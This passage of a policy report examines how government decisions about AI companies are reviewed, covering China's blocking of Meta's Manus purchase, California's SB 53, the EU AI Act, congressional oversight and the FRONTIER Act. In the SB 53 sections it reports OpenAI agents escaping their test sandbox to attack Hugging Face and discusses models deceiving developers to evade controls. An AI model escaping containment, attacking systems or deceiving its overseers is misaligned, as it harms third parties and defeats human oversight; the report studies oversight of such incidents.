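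Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and programming. Its founders developed the agent in China and moved the company's headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. On December 29, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, according to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides. 荣 puts the purchase price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

China's commerce ministry announced on January 8, 2026 that it would assess Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus, as Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* records. On April 27, the planning agency's review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reported that the statement was one line long and did not name Meta. Xinhua's *China announces decision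 ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives no ground for the decision except that the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations".

The statement did not identify those laws either. Lawyers at O'Melveny inferred from the office's name that it had used the security review rules, which took effect in 2021. The office had never publicly used this power before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls the decision probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector.

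Those rules apply to foreign investment made directly or indirectly inside China, but Manus's operating company was in Singapore. O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any legal entity, apparently so that officials could look past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. The government has a reasonable case for doing this, because a review that founders could avoid by moving their company abroad would protect very little, but it never made that case in public. Chinese founders with offices in Singapore still can't tell which connection to China counts: their nationality, where engineers wrote the code, or where the staff are located.

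Meta told MLex that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns*, 2026). The purchase still fell through, and Manus announced in August that it would become an independent company again, according to Zhang's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

The government has since given companies more guidance. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) describes new regulations on Chinese investment abroad, in force since July 1. The October list would also cover some of the technology in such deals. Private pressure from officials is harder to assess. *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* (Deng) reports that after the Manus decision, the planning agency's spokesman denied that the agency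 had ever told technology companies to refuse foreign money. If officials had given such advice by telephone, there would be no document to challenge.

### Which decisions a company can challenge

The October list falls under 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025), the revised Foreign Trade Law, which took effect in March 2026. Article 79 lets a company that objects to an official decision either apply for administrative reconsideration, an appeal within the government, or sue in court. But Article 80 gives way to other laws on dual-use items, and those offer less:

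| Decision | Law | Appeal within the government | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a licence for a technology in the catalogue | Foreign Trade Law | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing a licence for a dual-use item | Export Control Law | Yes, and the result is final | No |
| Banning a foreign investment on security grounds | Foreign Investment Law | No, because the original decision is final | No |
| An act of state, such as a decision on defence or foreign affairs | Administrative Reconsideration Law and Administrative Litigation Law | No | No |

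If the ministry refuses Baidu a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign customer's servers after the list is final, Baidu has 60 days to ask the ministry to reconsider. If the ministry upholds its refusal, Baidu can sue or ask the State Council, China's cabinet, for a ruling that nobody can appeal. In court, the ministry has to prove that its decision was lawful, and the judge can cancel it for weak evidence, a procedural breach or an abuse of power. Baidu cannot sue over the list itself, because courts do not hear direct challenges to rules that apply to everyone.

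Baidu would lose its right to go to court if officials treated the model as a dual-use item. JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion body, compares the two licensing systems, and the 2025 catalogue notice moved dual-use technologies into the stricter one. An AI tool that finds software flaws is an obvious candidate for dual-use treatment. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it also had a choice between two statutes, and that choice determined who could review the decision.

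Meta and Manus had no such route. American courts also have little power to review government decisions on foreign investment, but an appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond.

The exclusion for acts of state should be narrow. China's Supreme People's Court has defined them as acts that bodies such as the State Council or the Central Military Commission carry out in the name of the state, mostly on defence and foreign relations. An ordinary licence refusal by the commerce ministry does not fit that definition. But if the refusal were part of a dispute with the United States, the ministry could argue that it was an act of state, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to reject that argument.

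Chinese courts work under the party's leadership. Citizens sometimes win cases against local governments, but a central ministry defending a security decision is a much stronger opponent. There seems to be no reported case of an AI company suing over such a decision. A company that needs licences, state customers and permission to list its shares has good reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

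### Officials who answer upwards

Chinese officials have to explain their decisions mainly to their superiors. A commerce ministry official answers to the minister and to the party group that runs the ministry. The minister answers to the State Council and, above it, to the party leadership. The party's discipline commission stations its own inspectors inside ministries. Like American inspectors general, they have access to the files, but they report to the party and can end an official's career. Under Article 78 of the Foreign Trade Law, trade officials who abuse their powers, neglect their duties or leak secrets face disciplinary action, and prosecution if their conduct amounts to a crime.

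This meets much of Bovens's definition of accountability, and the possible consequences are harsher than anything the American officials in the Anthropic cases have faced. It can work quickly when a decision embarrasses the leadership. In December 2023 China's publishing regulator released draft limits on spending in video games, and Tencent and NetEase lost tens of billions of dollars in market value. Within two weeks Reuters reported that the party had removed the official in charge, and in January the draft disappeared from the regulator's website. The government never gave a full public explanation.

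Such a system is good at catching corruption, disobedience and mistakes large enough for senior leaders to notice, but bad at correcting errors the leaders share, because nobody below them can overrule them. It also relies on subordinates to report bad news that may damage their careers. Senior leaders will probably not hear about a small company that loses a foreign customer because of a badly drafted threshold. Officials who expect more blame for leaked technology than for a lost sale have a reason to refuse doubtful licences, although the party's wish for Chinese models to spread abroad also gives officials a reason to approve them.

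The National People's Congress, the legislature, formally supervises the State Council. It does not hold public hearings where opposition members question officials, as Pramila Jayapal questioned Jeffrey Kessler in July.

### A published draft and a private letter

The October draft treated companies better than the US Commerce Department treated Anthropic in June. Every developer could read the proposed rules, compare its models with the thresholds and object before the licensing requirement began. Anthropic received a private letter that took effect immediately and set no threshold.

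But publishing a rule does not ensure independent review. The Chinese commerce ministry helped write the list, decides with the science ministry which comments to accept, handles the licences and hears the first appeal. The American letter, by contrast, drew scrutiny from outside the department that made the decision. Within five weeks, the press had printed the letter, a customer had sued, and members of both parties had questioned the responsible official on the record, though none of them overturned the decision.

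China's commerce ministry can also temporarily ban or restrict exports of a specific technology that is not in the published catalogue if the State Council approves, under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Foreign Trade Law With IP Chapter*. Article 20 requires officials to publish the catalogue but not these temporary decisions.

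## Disclosure laws and protection for people who report from inside

When officials privately pressure an AI company, its staff may be the only other people who know. Laws that require companies to publish safety information and laws that protect employees who report wrongdoing could expose that pressure. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, does some of both. But it was written to address dangerous conduct by AI companies, and it reveals little about what the federal government asks those companies to do.

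### What SB 53 requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights, use outside assessors and decide whether to release a model;
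- publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months.

A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without human supervision in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

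All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to model weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
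- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the final bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a previous analysis by the committee, but legislators dropped that requirement.

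*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's logic as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law follow a similar model, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* notes that Illinois added independent verification. All three laws face federal opposition, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes to concern about overregulation.

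### The first year of reports

The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must send anonymised summaries to the legislature and the governor every year. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

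The first public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case, and the group had no right to bring one itself.

A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their closed environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all.

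Observers explain the gap differently. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly, noting that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. They think the harder condition to meet is the requirement that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Their reading fits the law's wording better, and it means a developer has to answer a difficult question about risk before it knows whether it must report anything.

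Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair concern about volume, but a report needs only the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A lower threshold would therefore add little work for companies.

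OpenAI too now wants California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September it also backed bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

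In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned that figure through its own investigation and made it public in the lawsuit.

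### Redactions and federal decisions

A company can redact its published documents where this is "necessary" to protect American national security, public safety, or its own systems and trade secrets, or where another law requires it. The company itself decides what is necessary. As far as the underlying concern permits, it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal. It must also keep the full text for five years.

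No official routinely checks these redactions. The law does not require a company to send anyone the unredacted version, or to ask a federal agency whether national security is at stake. The attorney general could investigate a suspicious redaction and demand the full text, but getting it might take a long fight. The state complains that in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

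The law does not cover decisions by the federal government. Its duties apply to developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law overrides it.

Companies also have to disclose little about their own dealings with officials. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, the launch still counted as deployment, so OpenAI had to publish a transparency report. But the law does not require the report to give the reason for a limited launch or name whoever asked for it, so OpenAI disclosed the request by choice. Giving officials a model purely for testing does not count as deployment, so a company that shelved a model after a government test would never have to publish a report on it.

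One clause bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they act reasonably and in good faith. A company could break this rule by inventing a safety problem to explain a delay that officials had requested.

### The European Union's exclusion

The EU AI Act of 2024 has stronger enforcement but explicitly excludes national security. Article 2(3) says the Act does not affect member states' national security powers, and it exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

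The act regulates models separately from the systems people build with them. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

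The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against a model provider.

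The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also sets a more useful threshold for reporting incidents. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. Most of what the AI Office receives is confidential, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the act allows the Commission to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn from the Commission about an incident that no American law required the company to report.

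Many models have both civilian and military users, so the word "exclusively" matters. Suppose a European developer sells a model to the public, and an army builds a targeting system with it. The developer still owes the AI Office its tests and incident reports for the public model, but the army's system falls outside the act. The office may therefore know a good deal about the original model but nothing about how it behaves after the army modifies it. If a police force later starts using the army's system, the act applies to that use. It is less clear whether the act covers a model that a company makes only for the military, because Article 2(3) mentions systems and not models.

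SB 53 has no general exemption for military customers. If an American developer substantially modifies its model for the Pentagon, it must publish a transparency report for the new version, although it can redact the report. But a contract that forbids publication would override the state's requirement, while a telephone request from an official would not. The Pentagon and a supplier can therefore remove the duty to publish by signing a contract that the public may never see.

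### Who has protection when they report

SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered colleague with the power to investigate. The report must concern either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

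Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter, without telling any officer or director about a report that accuses them. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

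These protections are serious but cover a small group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law does not cover a freelance tester, or a sales engineer who hears about a dangerous release. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but it helps little when officials have applied pressure without breaking any law.

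Federal employees' whistleblower protections depend on where they work. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers employees of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. They can give anyone, including a journalist, unclassified evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of authority or a danger to the public, unless a statute forbids the disclosure. They can take classified evidence to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, and in some circumstances to Congress.

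An NSA employee has fewer options. Federal law protects reports to supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. To send Congress a classified "urgent concern", the employee normally goes first to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether the concern is credible. The agency head then has seven days to forward it. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible. The inspector general told the committees that it existed. Intelligence employees who suffer retaliation generally have to appeal within the executive branch and cannot sue.

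A federal law protects employees of Pentagon contractors from retaliation when they report abuse of authority relating to a contract, or a substantial danger to the public, to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office or certain other officials. If the Pentagon provides no remedy for retaliation, the employee can sue. The law does not cover most matters that concern intelligence agencies, which fall under the narrower intelligence rules.

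The government's voluntary review of new models creates a further gap. An engineer with a security clearance may help the NSA test a model even though the company has no contract for that work. In that case, the laws for contractors may not apply. SB 53 would let the engineer approach California's attorney general, but giving classified information to a state official without authorisation could be a federal crime.

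The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect employees and independent contractors across the AI industry who tell federal officials or Congress about breaches of federal law or unaddressed dangers to public safety or national security. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to take these rights away. As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

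### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have begun to admit outside observers by agreement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

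OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The agreed scope of an outside investigation may matter more than the right to publish its findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission and found that about 700 agents had taken part. Mission Local reported that OpenAI restricted them to an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. Their report could therefore explain the agents' actions in much more detail than those of the managers.

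Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, these evaluators depend on the company's consent. They might still notice government pressure that no disclosure law would reveal, especially at Anthropic, where they have broad access. The company might then treat a confidential request from officials as a reason for redaction.

### An engineer who learns of undisclosed pressure

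Suppose a risk engineer at a large California AI company learns that a White House official called her managers and persuaded them to hold back a finished model. The company tells the public it needs more time for safety tests, but she knows the tests are complete. She has seen no classified information.

Holding back a model does not normally create a catastrophic danger, so her best argument under SB 53 is that the company's statement was materially misleading. If she has reasonable cause to believe that, she can tell the attorney general. She can also use the internal channel, though the managers who took the call may be among those who hear about her report. The law also protects her if she reports to a federal authority, but some federal officials may have been involved in the pressure. The attorney general can pass her report to the federal government after strongly considering any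 risk to national security.

Her position is stronger if the official instead pushed the company to release the model before finishing the tests in its own safety framework, because failing to follow the framework breaches SB 53 no matter who asked for it. The law therefore protects her better when the government wants a dangerous release than when the government suppresses a safe model for political reasons.

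For someone elsewhere with the same knowledge, the options would be:

| Where the person works | Who may be told, with protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI company in California, outside the risk team | A government agency, a manager, or a public body holding an inquiry | The person must reasonably believe that someone broke the law |
| Pentagon contractor | Congress, an inspector general, certain other federal officials, a court, or a responsible manager | The pressure must involve abuse or lawbreaking connected with a contract, or a danger to the public |
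| CAISI | Anyone, if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids disclosure | A disagreement about policy is usually not enough |
| NSA, or one of its contractors | A supervisor, an inspector general, the agency head, or the intelligence committees | Classified reports must follow set channels |
| AI company in the EU | An internal channel or the authorities, and the public if those fail or danger is imminent | The report must concern a breach of EU law, and national secrecy rules still apply |

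None of the American laws for company staff protects them if they go directly to a newspaper. Telling a reporter about an unclassified telephone call is not usually a crime, but the engineer could lose her job and face a claim for breach of confidence. It would be safer for her to contact a lawyer first, because a 2016 federal law lets her disclose trade secrets to a lawyer in confidence to report a suspected breach of the law.

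If the official's reason was classified, the employee can no longer lawfully tell California's attorney general the full story. She can tell an inspector general with the right clearance, who probably counts as a federal authority under SB 53. But if the company has no relevant federal contract, she would still have to show a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to be protected from dismissal.

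## What the US Congress and inspectors general can do, and the bills before Congress

An employee who takes evidence of secret pressure to Congress or an inspector general needs someone there who can act on it. Congress has wider powers over security decisions than any court because it can demand documents, withhold money and change the law. But during 2026, members who worried about the government's treatment of AI companies mostly wrote letters. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January, which will give many of these members the power to compel answers. Any bills that the current Congress has not passed will expire when the new one begins.

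### The powers Congress already has

Any member of Congress can write to an official, who can ignore the letter. In May 2026, for example, 35 House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). They wanted clear criteria for expanding, limiting or delaying access to powerful models, and prompt briefings for Congress when a new capability affected national security. They asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written plan within 45. Executive Order 14409, issued three weeks later, provided early access for trusted partners, but the administration has still not published the criteria.

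A subpoena is harder to ignore, but the majority party controls its use. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone, while a Senate chair usually needs a committee vote or the consent of the senior minority member. Enforcement is slow. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after the president he had served left office. Congress can also refer an official who defies a subpoena for prosecution, but the Justice Department rarely prosecutes someone who withheld information on the president's instructions.

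The minority party has one stronger tool, a 1928 law that lets any five members of the Senate's homeland security committee, or any seven of the House's oversight committee, require an agency to hand over information. It is unclear whether courts will enforce such a request, because the lawmakers in the leading case dropped their suit in 2023 before the Supreme Court could rule.

Closed briefings mostly go to the two intelligence committees. The president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to inform the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The duty fits AI decisions poorly. The NSA's decision that a model is dangerous might count as an intelligence activity, but a Commerce Department letter about exports probably would not.

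Control of funding is often Congress's most dependable means of pressure. Congress could, for instance, withhold part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) budget until the bureau publishes a standard for restricting AI models. The president could veto that condition only by vetoing the whole spending bill. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked in July for more than double its enforcement funding, which gives the committees bargaining power.

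The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is well suited to reviewing decisions that involve many officials because it can follow a decision from one department to another. An inspector general normally covers only one agency, and the White House does not have one. For the June letter to Anthropic, the GAO could compare what Treasury, the Commerce Department and Commerce's testing centre each knew. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. The office takes requests from the senior minority member of a committee, so the minority can start an inquiry without a vote. However, the GAO often struggles to get access to intelligence work, and a full audit commonly takes a year or more.

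### Inspectors general and the privacy board

The Commerce Department's inspector general could still learn a lot about the June letter. The office has a legal right to the department's files, including drafts, emails and test results, and can subpoena documents from companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has no power to stop an inquiry. The defence secretary can, to protect national security, block his own inspector general from investigating intelligence or operational plans, but Congress must then receive a report.

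However, inspectors general have become easier to intimidate. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could then have given notice and dismissed them again. The law can therefore delay a dismissal but probably can't prevent one, so an inspector general who investigated a decision the president had personally announced, such as the ban on Anthropic's products, would be taking a considerable risk.

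The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, is in worse condition. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member on a board that needs three to open a new investigation. It still lacked a quorum at the start of 2026. Even with all its members, the board could do little about most of the decisions in this field, because its remit is terrorism. It could examine an agency's use of AI to search intercepted messages, but it could hardly examine a decision to exclude a supplier.

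### The senators' letter of August 3

Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) asked the most thorough set of questions about the government's restrictions in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers in June, but argued that opaque and unpredictable decisions could push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that a blacklisted Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the June letter.

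The letter contains nine questions. The ones that bear most directly on accountability concern:

- the standards officials use to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict;
- the legal powers they intend to use, and whether these include export controls on foreigners inside the United States;
- the agencies and officials who assess the risk and make the decision;
- whether independent experts can take part in setting the benchmarks;
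- how a company can respond, including notice, deadlines, a chance to submit technical evidence, and an appeal.

The senators also asked what legal power officials rely on when they informally tell a company to change a model, particularly if they mention export controls as the alternative. They asked how officials record such demands under federal records laws. A truthful answer would have shown whether the government had demanded the changes Anthropic made to Fable 5.

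The senators sent the letter to six officials: the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. They did not send it to the defence secretary or the NSA director, although the order gives the latter the power to designate a covered model. The recipients could therefore say that someone else was responsible for the most important technical judgement.

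The senators wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, within 30 days. It is unclear whether officials replied. If they did, the public learned little from the reply, and the framework for reviewing models stayed secret.

None of the five could issue a subpoena, because their party was in the minority. Warner is the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). If he remains its senior Democrat in January, he will be in line to chair it and could ask the NSA's director the same questions in person.

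### The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model

The senators also called for a statute, and the most developed bill is in the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead its six sponsors. They introduced it on July 23, days after news of the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face.

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, the scale that California's SB 53 covers. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official.

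The power has two stages:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the secretary needs | A preliminary determination that the risk exists | A written finding with the facts and main reasons |
| Warning to the company | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent | A chance to request a hearing on the provisional order first |
| Time limit | 45 days at most, with no repeat on the same facts | 90 days, renewable without limit if the secretary makes a new finding each time |
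| Challenge | A hearing within the Commerce Department | The federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
| Notice to Congress | A copy and the preliminary basis within three days | A copy and the written finding within three days |

The copies would go to the commerce and judiciary committees of both the Senate and the House. The intelligence committees are not on the list, though much of the evidence would probably come from intelligence agencies. The secretary would also have to report twice a year on every order and challenge.

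If the act had been in force on June 12, when Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models, his letter would have had to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity", state what would end the restriction, and explain how Anthropic could fix the problem, if it could. Four committees would have had copies by June 15. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing that day and seen all the information Lutnick relied on, and he would have had to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

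The bill would not have got the case before a judge in the 18 days before Lutnick lifted the controls. The secretary has 30 days to decide after a company asks for a hearing, and courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only claims against the statute itself or the secretary's authority under it. On that wording, a company that thought an order was retaliation for its speech, the argument that Anthropic won in California, might have to wait up to 45 days to make that argument in court. Until then, only a hearing officer chosen by the secretary could hear its case.

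The sponsors could reply that a judge who mistakenly lifted an order in the first week might allow a disaster. That is a good reason to deny an automatic suspension, as the bill already does for final orders, but a weaker reason to exclude the courts altogether, since a judge can read secret evidence in private within days.

Another clause would allow officials, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. Any other action taken on that ground would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue over it. This is the bill's most important protection, but officials could avoid it by claiming a smaller danger. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might use Anthropic's models, not an imminent risk of 50 deaths. A future secretary could do the same under export law and avoid the act's deadlines, hearing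 and reports. The clause would work better if it covered every restriction on a model that officials justify on security grounds.

The rest of the bill is mainly about supervising companies. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private verifier with access to their unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. The GAO would report each year on whether these verifiers were independent of the industry. Developers would also have to report any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified.

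In return, the states would lose their own rules on these subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office names California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as those the act would override. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal act. But if federal officials asked a company to hide something, fewer people outside the federal government would have their own rules to enforce.

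In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on keeping models contained. In September, the legislation tracker LegiScan listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). It does not appear to have reached the House floor by early December.

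### Other bills

*House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. This may be the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced the day the article appeared and whose section 8 fits the description, but it may also be a separate bill.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger proposal by the same two members, the Great American AI Act, which they released as a discussion draft on June 4. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft's 269 pages also cover the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers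 of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act overrides state law on fewer subjects than the draft, but sets no end date for the override.

Another Obernolte bill would establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary can now rename or reorganise the centre at will. A statute would make that harder, and Congress could use it to require the centre to publish its findings.

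Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* concerns the Pentagon's use of AI. Companies that supply the Pentagon with frontier models would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights, tampering with training data or an attempted intrusion by a foreign adversary. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or alarming behaviour by a model. The defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the House and Senate Armed Services committees.

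The first reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael held that post when he wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. A supplier in a contract dispute might therefore have to send details of its security failures to the official on the other side. Under the bill, the NSA, Cyber Command and several other offices would also receive the reports, which would make it harder for one person to misuse or suppress them.

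Gillibrand would also limit the military's use of AI by law. The Pentagon could not use AI to select nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons. It could not use AI to track or profile Americans in the United States without express legal authority, apart from a few uses such as cyber defence and protecting its bases. It could field an autonomous weapon only if Congress approved that system by joint resolution, with exceptions mainly for defensive systems.

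These limits overlap heavily with the two prohibitions that Anthropic refused to give up. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and the bill would change which uses are lawful. That would answer the Pentagon's fair complaint that a supplier should not set military policy, because Congress would set it. The bill would also apply to every supplier, including those that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. For the most dangerous uses, a senior official would have to approve the system in writing, and the committees would normally get 15 days' notice before the Pentagon first used it.

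The bill would not help a supplier that the Pentagon had excluded. None of these bills appears to amend the two supply chain laws that the department used against Anthropic, so the next excluded company would face the same divided courts.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would let the government intervene earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes legislation that would require the leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a risky training run. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

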